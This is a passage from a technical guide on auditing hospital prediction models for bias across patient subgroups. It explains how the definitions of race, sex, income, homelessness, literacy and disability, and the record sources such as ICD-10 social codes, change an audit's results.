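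Privacy law also restricts the data an audit needs, which the European Union's AI Act addresses in Article 10(5). The article lets providers of high-risk systems process special categories of personal data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. These categories include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. They do not include income, housing, literacy, sex or age, which auditors can process under the ordinary privacy rules. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to widen the permission and delay the rules for high-risk systems, so auditors need to check the current consolidated text for its scope and dates.

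Britain's Equality Act 2010 protects nine attributes, the most of any of these laws. Unlike the revised Title VI regulations, it also bans indirect discrimination, in which a neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. Poverty is not a protected attribute, but Scotland and Wales have brought into force a separate duty that requires certain public bodies to consider socioeconomic disadvantage in their strategic decisions.

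Two sets of recommendations from 2024 leave the choice of attributes to the researcher. STANDING Together, which covers health datasets, asks data users to identify the groups at risk of harm in their setting. TRIPOD+AI, a reporting checklist for studies of prediction models, asks researchers to describe known health inequalities between sociodemographic groups and report the model's performance in key subgroups. Neither is legally binding. A study could follow TRIPOD+AI and still report performance only by race and sex.

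| Rule or standard | Attributes it names | Income, housing and literacy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Section 1557 rule (US) | Race, color, national origin, sex, age, disability | Absent |
| Title VI (US) | Race, color, national origin | Absent |
| Health software certification (US, 2024 version) | Race, ethnicity, language, sex, sexual orientation, gender identity, date of birth, social determinants, health status | Only through the general term "social determinants" |
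| AI Act, Article 10(5) (EU) | Special categories of data, such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation | Absent |
| Equality Act 2010 (Britain) | Age, disability, gender reassignment, marriage and civil partnership, pregnancy and maternity, race, religion or belief, sex, sexual orientation | Absent |
| STANDING Together | No fixed list | Left to the user |
| TRIPOD+AI | No fixed list | Left to the researcher |

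An auditor who starts from the law will tend to leave out poverty, housing and literacy, so the procedure starts from an existing list and adds legal attributes to it.

### Social determinants or sensitive attributes

Some researchers think that starting from protected attributes is the wrong approach. The position paper *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (Tang, London and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2025) argues that fairness research has concentrated on discrimination against individuals and overlooked the harm done by places and institutions. It uses "sensitive attributes" to mean intrinsic traits, such as race or sex, that law, ethics or custom protects.

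They define a social determinant more narrowly than WHO does, by three conditions. It must describe a shared context, such as a neighborhood or school, rather than an individual. It must vary largely because of social forces, such as public investment. If it is an average over a group of people, the group's boundaries must not depend on those people's characteristics. School funding per pupil in a zip code meets all three conditions. The zip code itself is only an administrative label, so a government can't improve it the way it can improve the schools there. The racial makeup of a historically "redlined" district fails the third condition because officials drew those districts according to residents' race.

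The definition suits research on neighborhoods better than audits. It excludes a patient's own income, homelessness or poor literacy because these belong to an individual, yet they are hardly intrinsic traits either. An auditor who used only social determinants and intrinsic traits would miss these attributes, which the laws already omit.

In their main example, Tang and colleagues took 2023 census data for California and grouped African American women by the Area Deprivation Index, which ranks places by socioeconomic disadvantage. Median annual income was $38,000 in the least deprived areas, $23,800 in the middle group and $18,800 in the most deprived. An audit by race and sex would put all these women in the same group, so even an intersection of race and sex can hide large differences in living conditions. The figures don't show that the areas caused the difference in income, and some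 relationship is built in, since the index itself measures economic disadvantage.

A medical example gives stronger support because its outcome isn't income. Tang and colleagues analyzed about 54,000 screening mammograms from some 45,000 patients in one US health system, which applied the same screening guideline everywhere. Among White women, the mean age at first screening differed by more than three years between the most and least deprived areas, and the median by nearly five. In a simulation that gave 10,000 screenings to the poorer region, replacing its screening ages with those of the richer region raised early detections from 1,367 to 1,461, or about 7%. The researchers caution that this is not a causal estimate.

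A mathematical model of college admissions illustrates a risk of remedies that use race alone. In the model, applicants live in a rich or a poor region, and only the region affects how well prepared they are. The college reserves places for an underrepresented minority. Unless the gap between the regions is large enough, applicants from the poor region who are outside the minority need higher scores than minority applicants from the rich one. This becomes more likely as the quota grows or the regional gap narrows. A hospital that reserved nurse visits by race could similarly pass over poor White patients.

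Tang and colleagues answer the objection that a social determinant is technically just another sensitive attribute. They reply that determinants differ in kind, because they describe conditions that people of different identities share and that policy can change. The reply is persuasive about remedies but less so about measurement. Their proposal, "Social Determinant Parity", would compare a model's predictions across levels of area deprivation with the same arithmetic used to compare them across races, so an auditor can add area deprivation to the existing list of attributes.

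Another objection is that the effect of race already includes the effect of neighborhood, since race influences where people live. Tang and colleagues respond that an estimate of race's effect doesn't show what improving the neighborhood would do. They are right, and a comparison between races also can't detect a disadvantage within one race, as the White women in the mammogram data show.

Audits still need to include race and sex. Laws use these categories, so a hospital that tested only for area deprivation could not tell whether it was meeting its legal obligations. Discrimination can also depend directly on a patient's identity. A doctor may take a Black woman's pain less seriously whether she lives in a rich or a poor area, and a language model's output can change with a patient's name even when the address isn't provided. The admissions model is not evidence against this, because it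 leaves out discrimination within institutions, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge.

Race can also matter through a physical mechanism that has little to do with neighborhood. Roy and colleagues cite a 2020 study of pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate oxygen in the blood. The devices missed dangerously low oxygen three times as often in Black patients as in White patients, probably because skin pigment distorts the measurement. A model that uses those readings could miss sick Black patients in every kind of neighborhood, and an audit by area deprivation alone might not detect the problem.

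### Worked example: a hospital readmission model

Suppose a US hospital wants to audit a model that predicts which patients will return within 30 days. As in Roy and colleagues, discharge planners and case managers see the score in the last days of a stay, and patients with high scores get early appointments, home nursing, help with medication and remote monitoring. The worse error is again to miss a patient who will return.

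The auditor therefore looks for reasons why the model might miss people in a group. A higher risk of returning is not enough. Patients who live alone may return more often, but the model will flag them correctly if it takes this into account. The table shows the result of the procedure.

| Attribute | How the model could miss these patients | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Race or ethnicity | Poor access to care leaves few earlier visits, which look like good health | Test; protected |
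| Sex | The model applies one standard to laboratory values that differ by sex | Test; protected |
| Age | Patients who die at home count as not having returned, so the model may learn that the frailest are low-risk | Test; protected |
| Disability | Diagnosis codes don't show what help a patient needs at home | Test with the crude categories available; protected |
| Preferred language | A patient misunderstands the discharge instructions, and nothing in the chart predicts it | Test; protected as part of national origin |
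| Housing | Homeless patients have few earlier visits and nowhere to recover | Test where the record shows it |
| Insurance type | Patients can't afford their prescriptions | Test as a proxy for income |
| Area deprivation | Clinics and pharmacies nearby are scarce | Test, using home addresses |
| Rural residence | Patients return to a different hospital, whose records the model never saw | Test only after obtaining those records |
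| Living alone | Nobody notices that the patient is getting worse | Omit for now; only free-text notes mention it |
| Health literacy | The patient misreads the medication list | Omit; no field records it |
| Sexual orientation and gender identity | Patients who avoid care after bad experiences have few earlier visits | Omit; too few records include them |
| Occupation | Manual workers go back to heavy work too soon | Omit; few records include it and most patients are retired |
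| Religion | No likely route to a missed readmission | Omit |

Race, sex and age are only three of the nine attributes to be tested. The law protects five of them, and the other four are included because of how the model could fail.

Several attributes depend on one another. A homeless patient may have no address and so no deprivation score, in which case a comparison by area leaves out some of the poorest patients without anyone noticing. Housing therefore has to be a separate attribute. When rural patients are readmitted to other hospitals and the audit data don't include those readmissions, a model that failed to flag these patients can look accurate.

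The auditor should distinguish between the reasons for omitting attributes. Religion is omitted because no route to harm seems likely, so leaving it out matters little. Harm is still possible with literacy, which is omitted only because nobody recorded it. To make the entry for literacy useful, the auditor could state that the audit did not test health literacy, that patients who misread their medication list may return without having been flagged, and that the hospital will add a reading question to its admission form so that the next audit can include it.

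## Defining the categories, from race to housing

Two hospitals can both report testing a readmission model on "disability" yet have compared different groups of people. One may have counted patients who receive disability benefits, while the other counted patients who have trouble walking or hearing. The definition of a category determines who belongs to it and how large it is, and can determine whether the model passes. Auditors should therefore copy the exact question and cut-off used to define each category into the audit plan before they look at any results.

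Statisticians, lawmakers and welfare agencies wrote most of the available definitions to count a population, enforce a law or ration a benefit. An auditor instead wants to identify the people the model could fail for the reason given in the audit plan, and the most official definition isn't always the best one for that.

### Race and ethnicity

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House agency that sets US statistical standards, revised its race and ethnicity categories in March 2024. OMB (2024) lists seven: White, Black or African American, Asian, Hispanic or Latino, American Indian or Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, and the newly added Middle Eastern or North African. One question covers all seven, and people may select as many as they like. Most federal forms must also offer narrower groups, such as Vietnamese under Asian or Haitian under Black.

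The main alternative is the previous US standard, OMB's *Revisions to the Standards for the Classification of Federal Data* (1997), which set out five races, with a separate question on Hispanic ethnicity, and counted people of Middle Eastern or North African origin as White. Much US data will follow that version for years. Agencies have until September 28, 2029 to update their forms, according to the law firm Ogletree, and OMB (2026) gave them until March 2027 to submit their plans. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026) reports that the 2027 American Community Survey, a large yearly survey that supplies much of the data on US neighborhoods, will keep the 1997 categories.

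The Trump administration has also proposed dropping questions about race and ethnicity from the 2030 census, according to NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026). Axios reports in *Trump's census plan could reshape voting maps, eliminate race questions* (2026) that the plan wouldn't remove the demographic questions from the American Community Survey.

Other countries use different racial and ethnic categories. The 2021 census of England and Wales had 19 detailed ethnic categories in five broad groups. The table shows how three patients would probably be classified.

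| Patient | US, 1997 | US, 2024 | England and Wales, 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Man born in Lebanon | White | Middle Eastern or North African | Other ethnic group (Arab) |
| Black woman from the Dominican Republic | Black, plus Hispanic in a separate question | Hispanic or Latino, Black, or both | Black (Caribbean) |
| Navajo man | American Indian or Alaska Native | American Indian or Alaska Native | Other ethnic group (written in) |

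It also matters who chooses a person's racial category. The Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) recounts that the 1977 US standard placed people of mixed background in the category that best matched how their community saw them. The 1997 revision preferred self-identification. If race matters because of how others treat a person, as Jones argues, the 1977 rule was arguably more relevant to an audit, since a triage nurse reacts to the patient's appearance. Hospital records often don't show whether the patient or a clerk chose the category.

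Many audits reduce race or ethnicity to two groups. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) tests a model that identifies depression from health records and compares White patients (73%) with non-White patients (27%). *Fairness in the prediction of acute postoperative pain using machine learning models* (Davoudi, Sajdeya and colleagues, 2023) uses the same split for orthopedic patients in Florida. In China, Liu, Zheng and colleagues divided patients into Han and minority, which puts Uyghur and Zhuang patients in one group although they live at opposite ends of the country and speak unrelated languages.

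Splitting patients into White and non-White gives larger groups, but it can hide most of a problem. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* reports that a model correctly identified 65% of the White emergency patients who needed admission, compared with 58% of Asian, 54% of Black and 49% of Hispanic patients. Combining the last three groups as "non-White" would produce a gap of 7 to 16 percentage points, depending on the local population, so the same model could look acceptable in a city where most non-White patients are Asian and poor in one where most are Hispanic.

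A leftover category causes a different problem. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* describes a study of 112,077 colorectal cancer operations in which four readmission models passed a fairness test for Black patients compared with White patients. The models failed the test only for "Other", which made up less than 6% of the cohort and may have included patients whose race the hospital had recorded wrongly. A hospital can hardly act on that failure, because nobody knows who is in the group.

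The standard racial categories may be too broad. In *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) used 418,000 emergency visits in Boston to test five risk scores on four broad racial groups and 26 narrower ones. Performance often varied more within a broad group than between the broad groups. For example, models trained on the hospital's data did significantly worse for Brazilian patients than for White patients as a whole on all three outcomes tested. That comparison uses a measure that depends partly on how common the outcome is in each group, but false positive and false negative rates also varied within the broad groups.

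The Boston hospital classed Brazilians as White. The federal definition of Hispanic or Latino mentions South American origin, so a Brazilian patient could reasonably choose either category, and that choice would determine the patient's group in an audit.

As groups get narrower, they soon become too small to test. The Boston data include 250 Cuban patients with 779 visits. About 3% of all visits led to a return within 72 hours. At that rate, Cuban patients would have about 23 returns, too few for an auditor to distinguish a moderate gap from chance. The practical answer is to collect data on narrow groups, report results for broad ones, and examine the narrow groups within any broad group that has enough patients.

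### Sex and gender

The US National Academies recommended in 2022 that surveys ask people two questions, one about their sex assigned at birth and one about their current gender. Comparing the answers identifies transgender people who describe themselves as "male" or "female", as many do. The alternative is a single field marked M or F. A January 2025 executive order set the meaning of that field for US federal agencies by defining sex as an "immutable biological classification" that does not include gender identity.

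For a transgender man who takes testosterone and has changed his legal documents, the two questions record female at birth and male now. A single field might contain M, if the hospital copied his driver's license, or F, under the executive order's definition. Either letter could mislead a risk model. He may still have a cervix and be able to become pregnant, but testosterone tends to move his hemoglobin and creatinine toward typical male values. A model that applied female norms to his creatinine could wrongly indicate kidney disease.

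Sasseville and colleagues found mislabeling in primary care studies, none of which separated sex from gender. An auditor who has only an M/F column can easily avoid this error by calling the column "recorded sex" and stating that the audit did not test gender identity.

Adding a gender question doesn't guarantee a usable group of transgender patients. Fewer than one in a hundred US adults are transgender, so 10,000 discharges might include fewer than 100 transgender patients and perhaps ten readmissions among them. Confusing wording can also put people in the wrong group. The 2021 census of England and Wales asked whether people's gender was the same as their sex registered at birth, and some respondents with limited English appear to have misunderstood the question. If even a small share of a large majority answer wrongly, they can outnumber the minority the question was meant to identify.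 A counterfactual audit avoids both the small sample and the misclassification.

### Sexual minority status

Sexual orientation concerns whom a person is attracted to, and gender identity is a person's own sense of their gender. In the National Academies' question on orientation, people choose the term that best represents how they think of themselves, such as "lesbian or gay", "straight" or "bisexual". The label "LGBT+", which Ji and colleagues used in their audit, combines orientation and gender identity. A transgender woman who is attracted to men belongs to the LGBT+ category but would answer "straight" to the orientation question.

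A gap for a merged LGBTQIA+ group is hard to interpret because the group combines sexual orientation and gender identity. Rennane and Morris (2025), in *A comparative analysis of self-identification and functional measures of disability*, found that among people with some indication of disability, those who identified as LGBTQIA+ were more likely to call themselves disabled. The result doesn't show whether this applies to gay men, transgender women or both. A chatbot might also harm these groups in different ways, such as by wrongly assuming that a gay man's fever is connected with HIV or wrongly attributing a transgender woman's chest pain to her hormones. Omar and colleagues avoided the problem by giving orientation and gender identity separate labels.

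In some surveys, researchers infer sexual orientation from household data. The 2020 US census asked couples who lived together whether they were "same-sex" or "opposite-sex", according to NPR, but did not ask about sexual orientation. A bisexual woman married to a man counts as a sexual minority when researchers ask how she identifies, but not when they rely on her household data. Household data also can't identify a single gay man as gay.

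Sexual orientation can also be defined by behavior. A man who has sex with men but calls himself straight doesn't count as gay or bisexual under a definition based on identity, but a clinician deciding whether to offer him drugs that prevent HIV would need to know about his behavior. An audit of sexual health advice might therefore define the category by behavior, while an audit for prejudice should use identity, because prejudice is a reaction to the label.

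### Income

Each year the US government publishes a poverty line, which rises with household size. In 2026 it is $33,000 for a family of four in most of the country. Researchers often divide household income by the poverty line, so a family of four with $66,000 has a poverty-income ratio of 2.

The ratio of a person's income to the poverty line is more useful than a record of whether they are poor. *Local Discrimination of Binary Classifiers via Localized AUC Functional* (2026) compares people for whom a classifier performed well with people for whom it performed poorly. The average ratio was 3.3 in the well-served group and 2.2 in the poorly served one. Both averages are far above the poverty line, so an auditor who only asked whether people were poor could have missed much of the difference. The poorly served group also had a smaller share of college graduates (12% against 32%), so income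 may not be the reason for the poor performance.

The poverty line is the same in San Francisco as in rural Mississippi. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) instead compares a family's income with the median for its area. It classifies a family as "low income" at up to 80% of the median and "very low income" at up to 50%. A San Francisco family of four with an income of $60,000 a year is at 1.8 times the poverty line and would not count as poor, but HUD would classify it as "very low income".

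The choice depends on how income could cause the error. If the auditor is concerned that patients can't afford their prescriptions, the local measure is better, because high rent leaves less money for medicine. The poverty line is better if the concern is access to Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, because eligibility is based on that line.

Hospitals rarely know what a patient earns, so audits use substitutes for income, which also have to be defined. Davoudi and colleagues scored the deprivation of each Florida neighborhood and divided the scores into thirds. Thirds are about equal in size by construction, so a hospital whose patients were nearly all rich would still have a "most deprived" third. The researchers also grouped patients by insurance. The "public" group included Medicaid patients and people who paid for themselves, while the "private" group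 included people in a Medicare HMO, a privately run plan within the public program for older Americans. Two 70-year-old neighbors with the same pension could therefore be in different groups because one had chosen an HMO.

### Employment

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts people as unemployed if they have no job, are available for work and have looked for it in the past four weeks. People waiting for an employer to recall them from a layoff also count. One hour of paid work in the survey week is enough to make someone employed. Everybody else is outside the labor force, including students, retirees and people too ill to work.

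The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses a scheme better suited to medicine in its large telephone survey of health behavior. Respondents can say they are employed, self-employed, out of work for less than a year, out of work for a year or more, a homemaker, a student, retired or unable to work. A 58-year-old roofer who stopped looking for jobs because of heart failure is not unemployed by the Bureau's definition, but in the CDC survey he would be "unable to work". An audit with only the categories "employed" and "not employed" would group him with healthy retirees.

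Merging these states can hide a serious failure. Suppose 1,000 patients who returned to a hospital had no job. Of these, 800 were retired, 150 were unable to work and 50 were looking for work. If the model missed 20% of the first two groups and 60% of the job seekers, it missed 22% overall. If it also missed 20% of employed patients, the auditor would see hardly any difference between patients with and without jobs.

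Conversely, if a model does badly for older people, a comparison by employment will show a gap even if having a job makes no difference, because most hospital patients without jobs are retired. Restricting the comparison to patients of working age removes much of this effect. Ji and colleagues used the label "unemployed", which tests how a model responds to a job seeker and doesn't cover the roofer.

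### Homelessness

HUD defines homelessness narrowly because the definition helps decide who can use programs with limited places. The rule in the Federal Register (2011) has four categories, and the main one covers people who lack "a fixed, regular, and adequate nighttime residence". *HUD Definition of Homelessness*, from the Kansas Department for Aging and Disability Services (KDADS), lists places where such people sleep, including cars, parks, abandoned buildings, stations and shelters.

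People who stay with friends or relatives count as homeless under HUD's definition if they will lose the place within 14 days and lack the resources or support to remain housed, according to the National Alliance to End Homelessness, an advocacy group. HUD's other categories cover certain young people and families, and people fleeing domestic violence.

Under one provision, a person who was in a shelter or on the street before entering an institution still counts as homeless on leaving if the stay lasted 90 days or less. A hospital that records the ward as such a patient's current residence would misclassify them.

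US education law defines homelessness more broadly than HUD does, including children whose families share other people's housing because they lost their own or can't afford any. Federally funded health centers also count patients in this position, known as "doubled up", as homeless. A woman who has slept on her sister's sofa since an eviction, with no date by which she must leave, is housed by HUD's definition and homeless by the health center's. About three in four students counted as homeless in US school data are staying with others.

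Each definition fits some of the ways patients can be harmed. Unlike a man living in his car, the woman on the sofa has a refrigerator for her insulin and a sister who might notice if she became confused. But she may have moved twice since the hospital last wrote to her, and her earlier visits may be in another hospital's records. An auditor should separate people in shelters or on the street from people who are doubled up, and compare each group with patients in stable housing. If an auditor uses HUD's definition and only two categories, doubled-up patients are counted as housed, which can worsen the housed group's results and make the gap between the two groups look smaller.

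### Literacy

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, treats people as literate if they can read and write, with understanding, a short simple statement about their everyday life. Very few patients in a rich country fail that standard, but limited health literacy is much more common. Healthy People 2030 defines personal health literacy as how well people can find, understand and use information and services to make decisions about health. A 2003 national assessment put 36% of US adults in the bottom two of its four levels of health literacy.

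Ji and colleagues used the word "illiterate" to describe patients, but it doesn't cover people who can read but not in English, or who can read but struggle to use health information. A retired schoolteacher from Mexico who reads only Spanish is literate by UNESCO's standard but can't follow a discharge letter in English. A salesman who reads the newspaper every day may be unable to work out from a chart how much insulin to take. A chatbot could respond sensibly to the word "illiterate" by suggesting pictures or a phone call and still send the salesman instructions he can't use.

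Full tests of health literacy take too long for a busy ward, so hospitals use short screening tools. One is a single question about how often a patient needs help reading material from a doctor or pharmacy. An answer of "sometimes" or anything more frequent suggests limited health literacy. The question would suit the admission form in the readmission example, though embarrassed patients may understate their need for help.

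Davoudi and colleagues used scores from REALM-R, a reading test in which patients read eight medical words aloud. They recorded health literacy as adequate only if a patient pronounced all eight correctly. The test's developers had used a looser cut-off, counting patients as at risk of poor literacy if they got six or fewer right. A patient who got seven right therefore had "limited" health literacy in the audit but was not at risk by the developers' cut-off.

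The audit classed 1,317 of the 11,540 patients with a score (11%) as "limited" and found no bias against them. This is weak evidence that the model works for people who struggle with medical information, because the "limited" group included patients who mispronounced only one word. Including them made the group more like everyone else, which tends to shrink any gap. The test also checked only pronunciation, so a patient could have scored eight without knowing what the words meant.

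### Disability

The international standard for measuring disability is a short set of six questions written by the Washington Group, a body set up under the UN's statistical commission. The questions, given in *Measuring disability and monitoring the UN Convention* (Madans, Loeb and Altman, 2011), cover difficulty with seeing (even with glasses), hearing (even with a hearing aid), walking or climbing steps, remembering or concentrating, self-care such as washing or dressing, and communicating. The four answers run from "no difficulty" to "cannot do it at all". *Harmonizing Disability Data To Improve Disability Research And Policy* explains that a person who answers "a lot of difficulty" or worse to at least one question counts as disabled.

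The American Community Survey has its own six questions, the ACS-6. Five cover the same activities, and the sixth asks about errands instead of communication. More importantly, the answers are only yes or no, so someone with moderate difficulty can count as disabled. Rennane and Morris linked the answers of 7,950 US adults who received both sets of questions in 2023 and also said whether they considered themselves a person with a disability.

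| Definition | Who counts as disabled | Share of US adults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Washington Group short set | At least "a lot of difficulty" with one of six activities | 10% |
| ACS-6 | "Yes" to one of six questions | Nearly 20% |
| Self-identification | "Yes" to the question about being a person with a disability | About 18% |
| Washington Group or self-identification | Either of the two | 21% |
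| ACS-6 or self-identification | Either of the two | 26% |

The groups differ in makeup as well as size. People who called themselves disabled but did not meet the Washington Group cut-off most often described a physical or mental disability, and 32% of them were working, compared with 62% of people who met the cut-off but did not call themselves disabled. Many of the latter group had trouble remembering, hearing or seeing. Women and Hispanic people were less likely to call themselves disabled, so an auditor who relies on self-identification will also have fewer women and Hispanic patients in the disabled group.

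The legal definition of disability in the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) includes physical or mental impairments that substantially limit a major life activity. In *Comparative performance of disability measures*, Landes, Hall and colleagues (2025) checked how well two sets of disability questions identified survey respondents whose conditions limited their activities and clearly met that definition.

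| Condition limiting the person's activities | Identified by ACS-6 | Identified by Washington Group set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hearing disability | 94% | 68% |
| Vision disability | 91% | 66% |
| Intellectual disability | 89% | 51% |
| Diabetes | 81% | 46% |
| Depression, anxiety or emotional problem | 80% | 46% |
| Cancer | 74% | 47% |

Neither set includes questions about mood, pain or fatigue, which helps explain the lower figures for conditions not covered by the questions. The Census Bureau planned to replace the ACS-6 with the Washington Group questions but halted the plan in February 2024, after researchers and advocates objected that the change would undercount disabled people. The Landes results support that objection for the usual cut-off, but they are weaker evidence against the questions themselves, because an auditor with the original answers can lower the cut-off to "some difficulty".

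Receiving disability benefits is a narrower criterion than the legal definition. US Social Security pays them only to people whose condition prevents substantial work and is expected to last at least a year or end in death. A deaf programmer with a full-time job meets the ADA and Washington Group definitions but receives no benefits. A former nurse with severe back pain may receive benefits yet report no more than "some difficulty" with any of the six activities. An auditor who identified disabled patients by their benefits would put the programmer in the comparison group and would not detect that the hospital's telephone follow-up was useless to him.

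### Worked case: four definitions of disability and one model

Suppose a hospital asks 10,000 patients the Washington Group questions and whether they consider themselves disabled. Assume their answers have the same proportions as in the survey by Rennane and Morris, although real hospital patients are older and sicker. The readmission figures are invented. One in ten patients in every group returns within 30 days. The model misses half of the returning patients who call themselves disabled but don't meet the Washington Group cut-off, compared with about 20% in every other group, perhaps because it relies on nurses' records of walking and washing, which contain little about back pain or depression.

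| Patient's answers | Patients | Returned | Returned but missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disabled by both measures | 660 | 66 | 13 |
| Disabled by Washington Group only | 340 | 34 | 7 |
| Disabled by self-identification only | 1,100 | 110 | 55 |
| Disabled by neither | 7,900 | 790 | 158 |

The next table shows what an auditor would report under each of four definitions. The ACS-6 row assumes that everyone who meets the Washington Group cut-off also answers yes to at least one ACS-6 question. Based on the survey's figures, the ACS-6 would then add about 530 of the 1,100 patients whom the model serves badly, and 470 patients from the last row of the table above.

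| Definition | Disabled patients | Disabled returners missed | Other returners missed | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Washington Group | 1,000 | 20 of 100 (20%) | 213 of 900 (24%) | −4 points |
| ACS-6 | 2,000 | 56 of 200 (28%) | 177 of 800 (22%) | +6 points |
| Self-identification | 1,760 | 68 of 176 (39%) | 165 of 824 (20%) | +19 points |
| Washington Group or self-identification | 2,100 | 75 of 210 (36%) | 158 of 790 (20%) | +16 points |

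If the hospital had decided beforehand that a gap above 10 points was unacceptable, the model would pass under the Washington Group and ACS-6 definitions and fail under the other two. The patients, the model and its mistakes are the same in every row. Under the Washington Group definition, the auditor would report that the model works slightly better for disabled patients than for others, because the 55 missed cases among patients with back pain, depression and similar conditions would count as errors among people without disabilities.

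The ACS-6 group is larger than the self-identified group but shows a much smaller gap, because it includes fewer of the patients the model fails and more of those it serves normally. An auditor with both sets of answers should report the four groups in the first table separately, which makes the 50% miss rate obvious. An auditor with only the Washington Group answers can still check patients who reported "some difficulty". In the survey, 76% to 85% of people who identified as disabled without meeting a functional definition reported at least that much difficulty with one activity.

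## Finding the attributes in patient records

For most attributes, a subgroup auditor can choose among several sources. In order of preference, they are the patient's own answer to a direct question, a routine screening questionnaire, a diagnosis code, the clinical notes, the patient's type of insurance, and the area where the patient lives. The earlier sources describe the person most directly, but hospitals often lack them. Insurance and address are available for nearly everyone but reveal much less about the individual.

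### The patient's own answer

Race, ethnicity and language usually come from a registration form. In *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information*, Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues (2026) linked the records of 5.86 million US primary care patients to their answers in the census and the American Community Survey. The records lacked race and ethnicity for 19.3% of patients and disagreed with the census answer for another 8.0%. Disagreement was least common among White, Black and Asian patients and most common among American Indian, Pacific Islander and multiracial patients. Together, the missing and mismatched entries changed the measured rate of diagnosed type 2 diabetes among Pacific Islanders by 24%.

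Some of these mismatches aren't mistakes. About 6% of people gave a different answer in the 2010 census than in 2000, and one person answers for a whole household. In other cases a receptionist guessed, or the form didn't offer the category the patient wanted. *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems* compares children's records with their parents' reports and finds the wrong race for as many as one in five children in one health system and one in nine in two others.

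An auditor should find out who filled in the race field. The auditor should also report patients with no recorded race as a separate group, because leaving them out of the results also leaves out any errors the model makes on them.

### Screening questionnaires

Many US hospitals ask patients a standard set of questions about money, food, housing, transportation and violence at home. Kukhareva, O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Documentation of social determinants of health for patients with type 2 diabetes*, counted the answers for 12 million adults in Epic Cosmos, a database that pools records from hospitals using Epic, the largest US vendor of patient record software. Depending on the question and the patient's race, between 11.2% and 31.5% of patients had an answer on file. One question asks whether the patient lacked a steady place to sleep, or slept in a shelter, in the past 12 months.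 It had answers from 20.5% of White patients, 19.2% of Black patients and 15.7% of Asian patients. On every question, American Indian, Asian, Hispanic and Pacific Islander patients were less likely than White patients to have an answer on file.

Cosmos includes only Epic's standard questions, so it undercounts screening at hospitals that use their own forms. Even allowing for that, the numbers are small for an audit. About 2% of those who answered the homelessness question said yes. At that rate, and with only a minority of patients screened, 10,000 discharges would include roughly 40 patients known to have been homeless.

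Patients' answers also change with the setting. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world evaluation of a transformer-based natural language processing system*, studied 414 patients in Florida who had answered both Epic's questionnaire and a confidential research survey. Unstable housing was reported by 22 patients in the research survey and 29 in the Epic questionnaire, but only three reported it in both. Lack of transportation was reported by 53 and 26, again with three in both. People may admit less to a clinic than to a researcher, though the two sets of questions also differed in wording and timing. An auditor who relies on a questionnaire should report its wording, its date and who asked the questions.

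### Diagnosis codes for social circumstances

The International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10), which hospitals use for billing, includes codes Z55 to Z65 for social circumstances such as education, employment and housing. Z59.0 is the code for homelessness. US hospitals have had these codes since October 2015. They are convenient because they are stored in a fixed field that any database can search.

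Doctors seldom enter codes for social risk. Chatterjee, Macneal and Roberts (2025), in *Measurement Bias in Documentation of Social Risk Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, found a social code on 2.1% of 7.07 million hospital stays in 2022, counting one stay per patient. Among patients with both Medicare and full Medicaid, who have low incomes, the share was only 3.7%. Use is growing in some settings. In *Use of Social Determinants of Health Z-Codes in Hand Trauma Patients*, the share of surgical patients with a code rose from 0.4% in 2015 to 4.1% in 2025.

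These shares don't measure how many patients with a need have a code for it, which requires a second source of data. *Accuracy of ICD-10 Diagnostic Codes for Identifying Housing Instability* (O'Brien, Owen and colleagues, 2024) used questionnaires from a Chicago health program for homeless people. Of the patients who reported unstable housing there, 28.2% had received a housing code at another local health system at some point in seven years.

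O'Brien and colleagues also report that 98.1% of patients with a code truly had unstable housing, and conclude that a code is almost always right. The figure is weak evidence for this because 99.2% of all 14,562 patients in the program had unstable housing, so codes assigned at random would have done as well. Of the 112 patients who never reported unstable housing, 78 had a code anyway. The study is good evidence that codes miss most people with unstable housing, but it tells us little about how often codes are false in an ordinary hospital.

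New Jersey's figures are lower still. In *Physician explanation of Z-coded homelessness in medicaid claims*, Enich, Tiderington and Cantor (2025) matched Medicaid claims from 2016 with records of homeless services. People who had used those services over a three-year period accounted for 97,577 hospital claims, and about 3,870 of these (4%) carried the homelessness code. Many of them probably had housing at the time of the visit, so the 4% probably understates how often the code was used for patients who were homeless. But the share was only about 10% among people classed as chronically homeless. One doctor told the researchers that the notes recorded which patients were homeless and that there seemed to be no reason to add the code.

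Codes are also unevenly spread. The table gives the share of Medicare patients with a social code, from Chatterjee and colleagues' comparisons within hospitals.

| Patients | Share with a social code |
| --- | --- |
| Stay for mental health or disability | 19.2% |
| General medical stay | 1.6% |
| Surgical stay | 0.7% |
| Fewest serious other illnesses (lowest quarter) | 2.8% |
| Most serious other illnesses (highest quarter) | 1.5% |
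| Two or more hospital stays in the previous year | 2.6% |
| No hospital stay in the previous year | 1.8% |

This skew can reverse a result. Patients with a social code were less likely to die within 30 days of discharge (4.2% versus 5.1%), even though hardship generally goes with worse health. Adjusting for age removed most of the difference. Coding also varies by race. In New Jersey, Black patients accounted for half of the claims from users of homeless services but only 36% of claims with the homelessness code.

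Some researchers have looked for homeless patients through the address field. *Change in address in electronic health records* describes a rule that counted patients as homeless if their home address was the hospital's. The researchers checked the charts of ten patients flagged as homeless and dropped the rule because the five it had flagged showed no other sign of homelessness.

### Worked example: codes that miss most unhoused patients

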